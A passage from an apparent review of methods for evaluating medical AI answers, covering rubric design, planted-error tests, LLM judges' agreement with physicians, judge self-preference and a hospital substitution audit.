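| Planted error | Reviews saying it could change care | Original scored higher | Paired AUROC | Altered answers with no specific criterion on the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 73% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 61% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 57% | 0.761 | 47% |
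| Over-triage | 72% | 47% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Omission | 94% | 34% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 0.593 | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 20% | 0.552 | 64% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 20% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 18% | 0.541 | 79% |
| Additional diagnosis | 72% | 19% | 0.524 | 80% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 16% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 19% | 0.516 | 95% |
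| Failure to ask for information | 56% | 0% | 0.335 | 33% |

The last row is based on only six pairs, and the clinicians saw only nine pairs of each type. Even so, the rows for doses and thresholds stand out because the rubrics detected these errors little better than chance, although every reviewer thought they could change care. A threshold error recommends the right action at the wrong cut-off, such as the wrong potassium level for going to hospital.

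The last column suggests why. Three language models labelled which question-specific criteria were at all related to each planted error, and the figures use their majority vote. A physician who reads a question about chest pain can predict that a good answer will mention emergency care, so a criterion for it is easy to write. Predicting every drug and number that an answer might include is much harder, especially when the answer is several hundred words long.

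A relevant criterion existed for 28% of the wrong doses, but it could not always detect the error. The labelling counted a criterion as relevant if it referred to the drug, so "recommends paracetamol" would qualify even though an answer with ten times the correct dose would meet it. When Farrow and colleagues analysed only the relevant criteria, the paired AUROC for doses was just 0.616.

A better judge helps detect some errors. The researchers regraded a similar set of 2,039 pairs with two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2. The paired AUROC for an unsupported additional diagnosis rose from 0.512 with GPT-4.1 to 0.780 with Gemini, so the judge had been a large part of that problem. For wrong thresholds, the AUROC was between 0.537 and 0.549 with all three judges, which suggests that replacing the judge does little when the rubric has no criterion for checking the number.

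Adding more criteria doesn't reliably solve the problem either. HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but the extra criteria broke many ties in favour of the altered answer. The paired AUROC was 0.573 for questions with the fewest criteria, 0.638 for those in the middle and 0.597 for those with the most.

### Criteria that bundle several requirements

A rubric that covers the right content can still distort scores if it groups several items into one criterion. Many criteria in HealthBench Professional ask for "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". Suppose a criterion worth 6 points asks for at least one of three warning signs. An answer that names one sign gets all 6 points, but it would get only 2 if each sign were a separate criterion worth 2 points. If the criterion instead asks for all three signs, an answer that names two gets nothing, but it would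 get 4 points from separate criteria.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split such criteria in this way and had the same judge grade the same answers again. In conversations with an "at least one" criterion, splitting lowered the average score by 8.4 points out of 100 when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote and graded the answers, and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded the same answers. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised the average by 18.9 points in the affected conversations. If the judge had simply become stricter, both averages would have fallen, so the structure of the criteria is the likely cause.

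The effect was much smaller over the whole benchmark, because most conversations had no such criterion. Dixit and Hosseini compared six models on 512 conversations, using two judges. Splitting every bundled criterion lowered the models' scores by between 0.6 and 2.9 points but didn't change their ranking under either judge. Adding a seventh model left only 313 conversations that all the models had answered, and on these, two models 0.3 points apart changed places under one judge. Bundling therefore seems to matter little for rankings unless models are almost tied. It matters more for absolute scores, such as a claim that a model scores 54%.

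Whether splitting raises or lowers scores depends on how many of the bundled criteria are penalties. If a rubric deducts 6 points for making at least one of three mistakes, an answer with one mistake loses only 2 points after the penalty is split, so its score rises. More than half of the "at least one" criteria in MentalHealthBench, a benchmark of mental health conversations, are penalties, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. Splitting raised most scores on MentalHealthBench, by up to 1.75 points, again without changing the ranking of the four models.

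Dixit and Hosseini advise benchmark developers to split bundled requirements into separate items. This makes sense when an answer should cover all the items, but not when they are alternatives. If either of two drugs would be suitable, separate criteria would give full marks only to an answer that recommended both. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the physician may have intended the original wording. Physicians should decide case by case, and they can state the rule in the criterion, for example "6 points for either drug, with no extra credit for both".

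### Looking for faults in the rubric

Bundling is one of eight faults in RIFT, a list of ways that rubrics fail. The examples here are invented and use the levothyroxine question:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective | "Explains the treatment well", with no standard for "well" |
| Bundled ("non-atomic") | One criterion for timing, supplements and blood tests |
| Ungrounded | "Gives the recommended dose", with no figure or source for the judge to use |
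| Misaligned or rigid | Accepts only "30 minutes before breakfast", although an hour is also fine |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about the dose |
| Hackable | A point for each side effect, so that a long list scores well |
| Low-signal | Only criteria that nearly every answer meets |
| Redundant | Two criteria that both reward taking the tablet on an empty stomach |

Aich and colleagues use a later version with nine faults, which adds badly chosen points.

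Dixit and Hosseini used language models to look for these faults in HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid and 97.7% of the conversations as lacking a needed criterion. But five models given the same job disagreed widely. They flagged 11.4% to 29.6% of criteria as bundled, 1.6% to 41.9% of rubrics as hackable, and 12.4% to 89.7% of rubrics as low-signal. They also picked out different criteria, with an average kappa between pairs of models of only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault. The same models agreed well when they graded answers, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88, so models that apply criteria consistently can still be unreliable judges of whether those criteria are good.

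Language models may also find faults too readily. Aich and colleagues planted faults in expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name each rubric's fault or say there was none. It named the right category, including "none", 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the unaltered rubrics as sound. Some of those rubrics may have had real faults, since experts make mistakes. Still, a model's list of faults is best treated as suggestions for physicians to check. Nobody has yet compared the HealthBench Professional figures with physicians' labels.

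### More specific criteria

A criterion that states the correct fact leaves less to the judge's own knowledge. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 490 pairs from MedHallu, a set of correct and false answers to questions based on research abstracts. They used three kinds of rubric: a general one that they wrote themselves, with 12 criteria such as "the response must be medically accurate"; one that a model called OpenRubrics wrote for each question, but in broad terms; and a detailed one from a system called RubricHub, with about 29 criteria per question. The paired AUROCs were:

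| Rubric | Qwen3-14B as judge | Llama 3-70B as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

The weakest judge with detailed criteria did almost as well as the strongest judge with general ones. GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the general rubric, so writing a new rubric for every question isn't enough. The useful criteria were mostly those that state a checkable fact. Removing those criteria from the RubricHub rubrics lowered the paired AUROC on the hardest pairs from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%.

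This test was unusually favourable to detailed rubrics because RubricHub was given most of the research abstract from which the correct answer came. A small model that only compared each answer with that text did almost as well. A physician writing a rubric for a new clinical question has no such text to draw on. On HealthBench, question-specific criteria had a smaller advantage over general ones, with paired AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.54.

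Specific criteria also make judges more consistent. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on whether an answer met a question-specific criterion with a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.31 for HealthBench's general criteria. (Physicians disagree about general criteria too, and the judge matches them only moderately well.)

### Criteria for known errors

The levothyroxine rubric could deduct 10 points for any dose above 200 micrograms a day. Reply A with the hundredfold error would then get 7 of 20 points, or 0.35. This works because someone anticipated the error and set a dose limit to catch it. The new criterion would not penalize an answer that told the patient to take three tablets after missing two.

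Farrow and colleagues tried a broader version, a rubric with one criterion, worth −7 points, for each of their 13 error types. Using this rubric, GPT-4.1 flagged 90.6% of the answers with fabricated evidence, 86.4% of those with over-triage and 61.8% of those with a wrong treatment. It flagged far fewer of the answers with wrong doses (30.8%), wrong thresholds (16.7%) and omissions (2.2%). A criterion that warns about wrong doses without giving the right one still relies on the judge model to supply the correct dose.

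GPT-4.1's apparent success at detecting fabricated evidence was also partly misleading. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still labelled 29 of the 30 as fabricated, sometimes on the grounds that a 2026 publication date was in the future. With real studies from before 2024, it was wrong in eight of 10 cases. A benchmark with this criterion would therefore penalise models for citing genuine research. Another criterion, for failing to ask for information, flagged about 45% of the original answers.

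Evaluators need to test any new criterion on answers that contain the error it targets, to see how often the judge catches it, and on good answers, to count the false alarms. They can make the flawed answers by planting the error. The good answers should include features that the judge might mistake for the error, such as real citations or unusual but correct doses.

### Rubrics from clinical guidelines

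Guidelines already contain many of the doses and thresholds that physicians leave out of rubrics. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a lung cancer benchmark of 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, generated automatically from a US guideline and the studies found by following its citations back three steps. A software agent searched these sources for evidence on each question, drafted an answer and turned it into criteria, recording the sources it used. The positive criteria cover what an answer must, should or could usefully include. The negative criteria range from irrelevant text to critical errors, such as recommending a drug that the patient must not take.

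Unlike HealthBench's scoring, this method sets the score for the whole question to zero if the reply contains a single critical error. Otherwise, credits and penalties add up as usual, and the result is limited to between 0 and 1. If the levothyroxine rubric had listed the hundredfold dose as a critical error, Reply A would have scored 0 instead of 0.85, however good the rest of its advice was.

The rule applies only to errors listed in the rubric. The rubrics list about two critical errors per question on average, and some questions have none. Chen and colleagues report that their automated evaluation agreed with five senior clinicians 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the rubrics omit dangerous errors. Planting errors in the answers, as Farrow and colleagues did, would test for that.

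Guideline-derived rubrics should be most useful for doses and thresholds, since Chen and colleagues' judges have to check numbers and units. These rubrics are less suitable for questions that the guideline doesn't settle, and they penalise answers that follow a newer edition or a different country's guideline. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that physicians still need to check the rubrics.

### Checking claims against outside sources

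A fact check can catch errors that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate. Farrow and colleagues built a simple one in which GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, about 32 on average, turned each claim into a Google search and decided whether the results supported it. They ran it on 380 pairs of answers that the HealthBench rubric had scored as ties.

The system identified the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the altered answers and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those cases. Together, these rates mean it detected about 78% of the planted errors, which the rubric had missed completely. It did well on wrong doses, finding about 83%. The researchers left out omissions because an omission contains no claim to check.

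However, it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the originals, but many were probably correct statements that a quick search failed to support. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious error. At these rates, the system would flag about 8 of those 10 and 50 of the other 90. Only about one in seven flagged answers would contain a serious error, so subtracting points for every flag would mostly penalize sound answers.

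The flags are more useful for deciding what physicians should read. In this example, physicians would read 58 answers instead of 100 and miss two of the 10 errors. Better sources might improve this modest saving. Farrow and colleagues considered MedScore, a more thorough system that checks claims against a medical library, but it produced about 170 claims per answer, and checking them all would have exceeded their budget. It would cost less to check only claims that contain a dose or a threshold, where rubrics are weakest and a drug reference can often show whether the claim is correct.

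## Measuring how well an automated judge agrees with physicians

A rubric can list the right criteria and still produce wrong scores if the judge applies them differently from a physician. To check this, evaluators have physicians grade a sample of the same answers and compare the two sets of grades. A few hundred physician ratings may be enough, but the result holds only for the kinds of task, language and answer in the sample.

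### Drawing the sample and comparing the ratings

Physicians should check the judge on a random sample of the answers it will grade in the real evaluation. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* instead had four clinicians check the judge on nine answers chosen to cover a wide range of quality. Nine answers are too few to reveal an occasional serious mistake. Picking very good and very bad answers also makes agreement look better, because almost any judge can tell them apart.

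An automated judge should be checked against physicians in each language the benchmark covers. *HealMed* (2026) compared a judge with medical experts in three Asian languages, using a concordance coefficient that reaches 1 only when both give identical scores. The coefficient was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese. These figures are rough because there were only 15 questions per language, but the Thai result isn't enough to assume that the judge works in Japanese.

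At least two physicians should rate each answer, independently and blind. If evaluators use some of the ratings to tune the judge's instructions, they need to test the judge on others. Otherwise, the test would partly measure how well the instructions fit those particular answers. *AI Consilium*, a benchmark of second opinions on difficult cases, used 80 cases for tuning and 30 for testing.

The evaluator then calculates how well the judge agrees with the physicians and how well the physicians agree with one another. A kappa of 0.6 between the judge and the physicians is poor if the physicians agree with one another at 0.9, but about as good as anyone could expect if they agree at 0.6.

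Each criterion needs its own figures. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a judge, a senior ophthalmologist and a resident on 640 answers to questions about eyes. The kappas for two of the criteria were:

| Criterion | Judge and ophthalmologist | Resident and ophthalmologist |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Average of the two | 0.61 | 0.62 |

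The averages are almost identical, but the judge agreed with the ophthalmologist more than the resident did on accuracy and less on completeness. Someone who looked only at the averages might trust this judge to find missing warnings.

A random sample often contains few dangerous answers, and Genovese and colleagues list the shortage of high-harm examples among the limits of existing studies. If 5% of answers are unsafe, 300 random answers will include about 15 unsafe ones. Even if the judge catches all 15, its true sensitivity could be as low as 78%. Evaluators can add answers with known errors, but they should report those results separately because the added answers change how often the judge and physicians agree, so the results no longer reflect ordinary use.

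Evaluators need to recheck a judge's agreement with physicians after changing the judge model, rewording the prompt, or switching from scoring single answers to comparing pairs. The switch in format matters because, as *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* points out, different formats fail in different ways.

### Tasks on which judges do well

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, report some of the closest agreement. They tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between an AI assistant and 112 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic. Two physicians independently sorted each exchange into one of four categories, based on whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant handled it properly. They discussed any disagreements and brought in a third physician if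 necessary. The judge's category matched the physicians' in 93.1% of cases (kappa 0.852).

The judge's prompt contained approved clinical material, worked examples and a decision tree for checking first whether the question was in scope and then whether the answer was adequate. The researchers refined these instructions on 132 questions that two physicians made up, before applying them to questions from real patients.

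The judge passed 35 (about 10%) of the 357 exchanges that the physicians considered mishandled. Not all of these were dangerous, since the physicians also counted needless emergency advice and questions the assistant failed to answer as mishandling. The average patient contributed more than 11 exchanges, so the published confidence interval for kappa, 0.823 to 0.882, is probably too narrow.

Collaco and colleagues compare their result with that of the record-summary judge mentioned earlier, which reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human evaluators. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford and colleagues (2025) gave that judge a detailed quality rubric that its developers had already validated for human evaluators.

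HealthBench's judge has the simpler task of deciding whether a reply meets one criterion. OpenAI measured its agreement with physicians by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the score was 0.709. In 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on 3,000 randomly chosen examples and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians. A judge that marked every criterion as met would score only about 0.44. The check covers only HealthBench's general criteria, so it is indirect evidence about the question-specific ones, which are far more numerous.

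For MedHELM, a suite of 35 medical benchmarks, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of three LLM judges, which they call a jury. The jury's intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.47, compared with an average of 0.43 between clinicians. This result is weaker than it first appears, because the comparison used only 56 cases and the 95% interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury agreed with clinicians more than they agreed with each other on 25 answers to patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52), and less on 31 clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46).

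BERTScore, an older formula that measures how similar a text is to a reference, reached 0.44 on the same 56 cases. It also scored higher than the clinicians, although it cannot check whether a dose is safe.

In the three stronger results, the judge had explicit rules to apply: a single criterion, a detailed rubric or a decision tree, whereas MedHELM's jury gave broad ratings for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Genovese and colleagues also conclude that judges come close to clinicians when the task depends on properties observable in the text.

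Giving the judge evidence can also make a large difference. In *MATRI* (2026), a study of a maternal health assistant, early versions of the judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. The paper describes two changes as critical: giving the judge the passages the assistant had retrieved, and telling it to check claims against them instead of relying on its own knowledge.

### Ten physicians and nine judges

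Few studies have enough physicians to show how a typical one compares with a panel. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, by Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, is an exception. It introduced MedQADE, a German benchmark of 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their exams. Each question is a sentence with one gap, such as "The hormone that lowers blood sugar is ___." Five language models filled in every gap, producing 19,000 answers. The researchers chose four fifths of the questions from those where no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, so the physicians spent most of their time on answers that software can't mark by simple matching.

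All ten physicians rated 200 of the questions. Two physicians rated each of the other 3,600, and the tenth physician added a rating if those two left any answer undecided. The physicians marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it. In February and March 2026, the researchers gave the same criteria to nine language models, each run at its lowest available reasoning setting.

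On the 200 shared questions, the average kappa was 0.612 between two physicians and 0.709 when Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. The second figure is the right baseline for the automated judges, because the researchers compared them with the majority of all ten physicians. A majority filters out individual errors, so it is easier to agree with than a single physician.

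| Rater | Kappa with the majority | Agreement | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average physician | 0.709 | 88.3% | 2.7% to 13.7%, by difficulty |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8% | Never |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5% | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.602 | 83.0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.595 | 83.6% | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.560 | 82.1% | 0.51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.558 | 81.0% | 0.11% |
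| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 82.0% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 78.8% | 4.23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2% | 6.41% |

Gemini 3 Flash came close to the average physician. If both models had been compared with 0.612 instead, Gemini 3 Flash would have looked better than the physicians and GPT-5.4 Mini would have looked as good as them. The 95% interval for Gemini 3 Flash is 0.619 to 0.754, so it could be as good as a physician or noticeably worse.

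Combining judges barely helped. The researchers tried every panel of three, five or seven judges from the seven strongest models, and the best majority vote reached 0.695. That small gain is probably overstated, because they chose the panel using the same 200 questions used to score it.

MedQADE's answers are only a word or a short phrase, so grading them is much closer to marking an exam than to assessing half a page of advice. A judge that grades them well therefore still needs a separate check on longer answers.

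### Favouring its own answers

A judge may be more generous to answers that it wrote itself, a tendency called self-preference. Five of the nine judges in MedQADE had also written answers. Philipp and colleagues counted "correct" as 1 and "incorrect" as 0, and compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with the verdicts of judges from other model families:

self-preference = average of (own verdict − mean verdict of judges from other families)

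Four of the five models scored their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points higher than the outside judges did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, scored its own 4.4 points lower. Judges also favoured answers from a related model in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. The two best answering models were 9.4 points apart in the physicians' ratings (66.0% and 56.6%), so a bias of this size could put the wrong one first.

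However, a judge that is lenient with every model will also appear to favour itself on this measure. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of its own answers and the outside judges accept 60% of them, while for other models' answers the figures are 55% and 48%. Seven points of the ten-point gap on its own answers are then general leniency, and three are self-preference. General leniency does less harm to a ranking because it raises every model's score.

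Shared mistakes may explain part of the remaining difference. A model that has learned a wrong dose will give that dose when it answers a question and accept it when it grades an answer. Hiding the answering model's name from the judge won't prevent this.

In Collaco and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran both the assistant and the judge. The judge was slightly stricter than the physicians overall, rating 71.1% of exchanges as properly handled, compared with their 72.2%. This is some evidence against general favouritism, but some of the 35 failures that the judge passed may be mistakes that the two systems share. Running a judge from another developer on the same exchanges would help to show how many.

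Where possible, the judge should come from a different model family than the models under test. No single judge can meet this condition when a benchmark compares models from every major developer. Researchers can instead use two judges from different families and check whether each favours its own family more than the other judge does.

### Declining to judge

Physicians in MedQADE abstained more often on harder questions, with the median rate rising from 2.7% for the questions they rated easiest to 13.7% for the hardest. Seven of the nine model judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained in 19,000 ratings each. The two weakest judges abstained most, and their abstentions had little connection with question difficulty.

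If a judge never abstains, its verdicts don't show which ones a physician should check. But abstaining helps only if the judge abstains more often on answers it would otherwise get wrong. Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 12% of answers. Passing a random tenth of the answers to a physician would leave that rate unchanged for the rest, but if that tenth contained half of the disagreements, the rate for the rest would fall to about 7%.

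Evaluators should let the judge abstain. In *AI Consilium*, the judge could return "not evaluable", and the researchers left those cases out of the average instead of counting them as zero. Evaluators should always report agreement next to the share of answers the judge graded, because skipping difficult answers can raise agreement.

### Broader criteria, weaker agreement

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) got much less encouraging results in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. They compared five automated judges with six Rwandan clinicians on about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers. Five language models and local clinicians had written the answers. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 broad criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context.

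The researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude 4.1 Opus met this standard on four of the 11 criteria, and no other judge met it on more than three. The best weighted jury met it on five, but the researchers had chosen its weights to match the clinicians' scores on the same data.

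Comparing average scores is a lenient test, because a judge can match the clinicians' average and still rate individual answers differently. If clinicians give two answers a 2 and a 4, and the judge gives them a 4 and a 2, both average 3. Agreement on individual answers was low. Weighted kappa, an agreement measure that penalises large differences more heavily, averaged 0.22 between judges and clinicians, 0.32 between clinicians and 0.53 between judges.

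The judges failed completely at assessing demographic bias. Nearly all of them gave every answer a perfect score, although the clinicians saw problems in some of the answers, and combining the judges into a jury didn't help.

Some judges also gave longer answers higher ratings, despite an instruction to ignore length. An increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.2 for the clinicians, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The odds of a higher rating from the clinicians were 2.65 times as high for answers written by other clinicians. This may be bias, or those answers may have suited Rwandan clinics better.

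Williams and colleagues used a simple prompt without Rwandan guidelines, and they acknowledge that adding them might narrow the gap. Their results are a poor guide to what a carefully prepared judge can do, but many evaluations use prompts no better than theirs.

Specific criteria seem to bring judges closer to physicians. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) validated their benchmark by having two physicians grade answers to 50 randomly chosen cases against 292 criteria. The total case scores from a judge using these criteria correlated at 0.54 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a judge that gave an overall rating without a rubric. With 50 cases, the 95% intervals are about 0.31 to 0.71 and −0.02 to 0.50, so the advantage is likely but not certain.

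On individual criteria, the judge's agreement with physicians had a macro-F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.89 between physicians. Yan and colleagues conclude that the judge "effectively proxies human judgment", which is generous given that gap.

GPT-4.1 was the judge on both LiveMedBench and HealthBench. Its macro-F1 is lower on HealthBench (0.71), but it appears to be as good as a physician there because physicians agree with one another much less on HealthBench's general criteria (0.68) than on LiveMedBench's case-specific ones (0.89). A judge can therefore reach "physician level" without being very accurate if the physicians often disagree.

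### How high agreement can hide danger

Suppose that physicians review 1,000 answers and call 50 of them unsafe. The judge flags 20 of these, along with 10 that the physicians consider safe:

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: unsafe | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Physicians: safe | 10 | 940 | 950 |

The judge and the physicians agree on 960 answers, or 96%, but a judge that never flagged anything would still have 95% agreement. Since the judge and the physicians would agree on 92.3% by chance alone, kappa is only 0.48, which counts as "moderate" agreement on a widely used scale. Neither the 96% nor the kappa shows that the judge missed 30 of the 50 unsafe answers, or 60%.

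The imbalance is more extreme in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026), which used a software "patient" to test an AI system that works up emergency cases. The researchers checked whether this patient answered consistently when they reworded a question. A physician and an LLM judge agreed on 99.5% of 622 pairs of answers. But the physician found 99.4% of the pairs consistent, which left only about four to test whether the judge notices an inconsistency. A judge that approved every pair would have agreed with the physician 99.4% of the time.

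For a safety check, evaluators should publish the full table of judge and physician verdicts, or at least the number of unsafe answers and how many of them the judge flagged.

### Equal agreement, different errors

Even a judge that matches physicians' agreement with one another may make different mistakes. Suppose that the 50 unsafe answers consist of 25 wrong doses and 25 missed emergencies. A physician working alone happens to have exactly the same totals as the judge, with 20 unsafe answers caught and 10 false alarms. Both have 96% agreement with the panel and a kappa of 0.48, but they could catch very different errors:

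| | Wrong doses caught | Missed emergencies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 10 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Judge | 0 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

If the physician's misses are random, adding colleagues will catch more errors of both kinds, but running the judge three times may still catch no wrong doses. A developer using the judge's scores to choose between model versions would also get no warning if the newer version made more dosing errors.

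This concern is realistic. HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but it flagged only 31% of the wrong doses that Farrow and colleagues planted, even with a criterion that specifically penalised them. Li and colleagues describe another consistent error, in which judges grading diagnosis codes confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones and so inflated the models' scores.

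Agreement between automated judges is weak evidence that they are right, so a second judge may not reveal such errors. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, two judges' ratings correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with human ratings. The judges gave nearly everything close to full marks, which by itself can weaken a correlation, but Williams and colleagues also found that judges agreed more with one another than with clinicians.

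Evaluators can look for consistent errors by reading the cases where the judge and the physicians differ and sorting them by type of error, length, language and the model that wrote them. Collaco and colleagues did part of this for 50 good answers that their judge had rejected. In 25 of them, the judge had applied a stricter standard of detail than the physicians, and it had rejected another 10 for generic or overcautious emergency advice. They did not do the same for the 35 failures that the judge had passed, although those cases matter more for patients' safety.

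## Testing whether the automated judge changes the conclusion

An automated judge can agree with physicians in nearly every case and still lead a buyer to the wrong model. Suppose physicians compare models A and B on 100 cases, preferring A's answer in 52 and B's in 48. The judge agrees with them in 95 cases but picks B in five where they preferred A, so B wins 53 to 47. Conversely, a judge that gets many individual verdicts wrong may still pick the right winner if its mistakes cancel out or if one model is far ahead.

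A substitution test measures this directly. It replaces the physicians' ratings with the judge's and counts how many decisions change:

1. Write down the decision and the rule behind it, such as "choose the model with more wins" or "delay the release if more than 2% of answers contain a serious error".
2. Have physicians rate a random sample of the answers, and combine their ratings into one verdict per answer.
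3. Run the judge on the same answers, with the prompt and settings it will have in the real evaluation.
4. Apply the rule to the physicians' verdicts and then to the judge's.
5. Count the verdicts that changed, note their direction, and check whether the final decision changed too.
6. Repeat the comparison with one physician in place of the judge and the rest of the panel as the standard. Some verdicts will change here as well, and the judge's result means little without this baseline.

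### The Essen audit

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues at University Hospital Essen ran such a test for *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, published in November 2026. They used four sets of German texts that the hospital's clinicians had already rated:

| Texts | What the raters did | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Scored seven criteria from 1 to 5 | Three or four clinicians per summary |
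| 97 summaries of nursing records | Scored eight criteria from 1 to 5 and answered two yes-or-no questions about stigmatising language | At least four per summary |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one human-written and one model-written | Chose the better text, or a tie, on five criteria | Four clinicians per pair |
| 710 sections of letters explaining a cancer board's advice to patients | Marked errors and their severity | Two oncologists per section |

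The six judges were open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. Pakull and colleagues left out closed models because European data protection law restricts sending patient records to outside companies. The judges came from Alibaba, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and one, Google's MedGemma, had extra medical training.

The researchers tried four set-ups of the automated judge. The simplest prompt contained only the criteria as the human raters had seen them. A second added the detailed rules from the raters' training handbook, and a third added example judgments. The fourth took a majority vote of three models. Every judge ran three times on every item.

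The researchers picked one well-aligned judge for each format. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, given example judgments, replaced the clinicians for scores and pairwise comparisons. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, given the detailed rules, replaced the oncologists.

| Format | Effect of substituting the judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 57.2% of rating categories changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Pairs | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
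| Error detection | 10% of major or critical errors missed | 5% to 18% |

If anything, these results make the judges look slightly better than they are, because the researchers chose them using the same ratings they then tested them on. But the differences between the leading judges were too small to tell which was best.

### Scores that agree but point the wrong way

The 57.2% is less bad than it sounds, because clinicians also differ from one another. On the report summaries, their average deviation was 0.53 points on the five-point scale. If most of those deviations were a single point, a clinician would also have changed about half of the rating categories. Every judge still had a significantly larger average error than the clinicians on the report summaries, but on the nursing summaries most judges' errors were about the same size as a clinician's.

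By the usual agreement statistics, though, the judges looked good on both sets. Pakull and colleagues used a chance-corrected measure called Gwet's AC2, on which 1 is perfect agreement, and the judges' averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.87. Agreement can be this high while so many ratings change because AC2, in the version they used, gives partial credit for near misses:

credit = 1 − (difference in points ÷ 4)²

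A rating that is one point off gets 94% of full credit, and one that is two points off gets 75%. A judge that rated every summary one point too high would therefore get 94% before the correction for chance, even though every rating would be wrong.

Something like this happened with gpt-oss-120b. Its errors mostly ran in one direction, and the direction depended on the criterion:

| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
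|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Organised | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The figures are average differences, in points, between the judge's scores and the clinicians' scores. The largest was for succinctness in the report summaries, which the judge rated 1.31 points higher than the clinicians did.

This pattern could mislead a developer who uses the judge's scores to improve the summaries. The judge rated the summaries lower for thoroughness than the clinicians did and much higher for brevity, so the developer would naturally add material, even though the clinicians were less satisfied with the length. The inflated accuracy scores are more dangerous because they could lead a hospital to stop checking for factual errors.

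The usefulness row shows why a correction based on one type of summary may not work for another. The judge's scores were half a point too high on the report summaries but too low on the nursing summaries, so subtracting half a point everywhere would make the nursing scores less accurate.

### Winners that changed, and one that didn't

With 35 pairs and five criteria, there were 175 decisions about which discharge summary was better, and 73 of them changed. The totals were:

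| | Human-written better | Tie | Model-written better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 84.6% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.3% | 0% | 33.7% |

Fourteen of the 73 changes were unavoidable, because the clinicians had called those comparisons ties and the judge never gave a tie. The totals imply that in at least 46 of the other 59, the clinicians preferred the human-written summary and the judge chose the model-written one.

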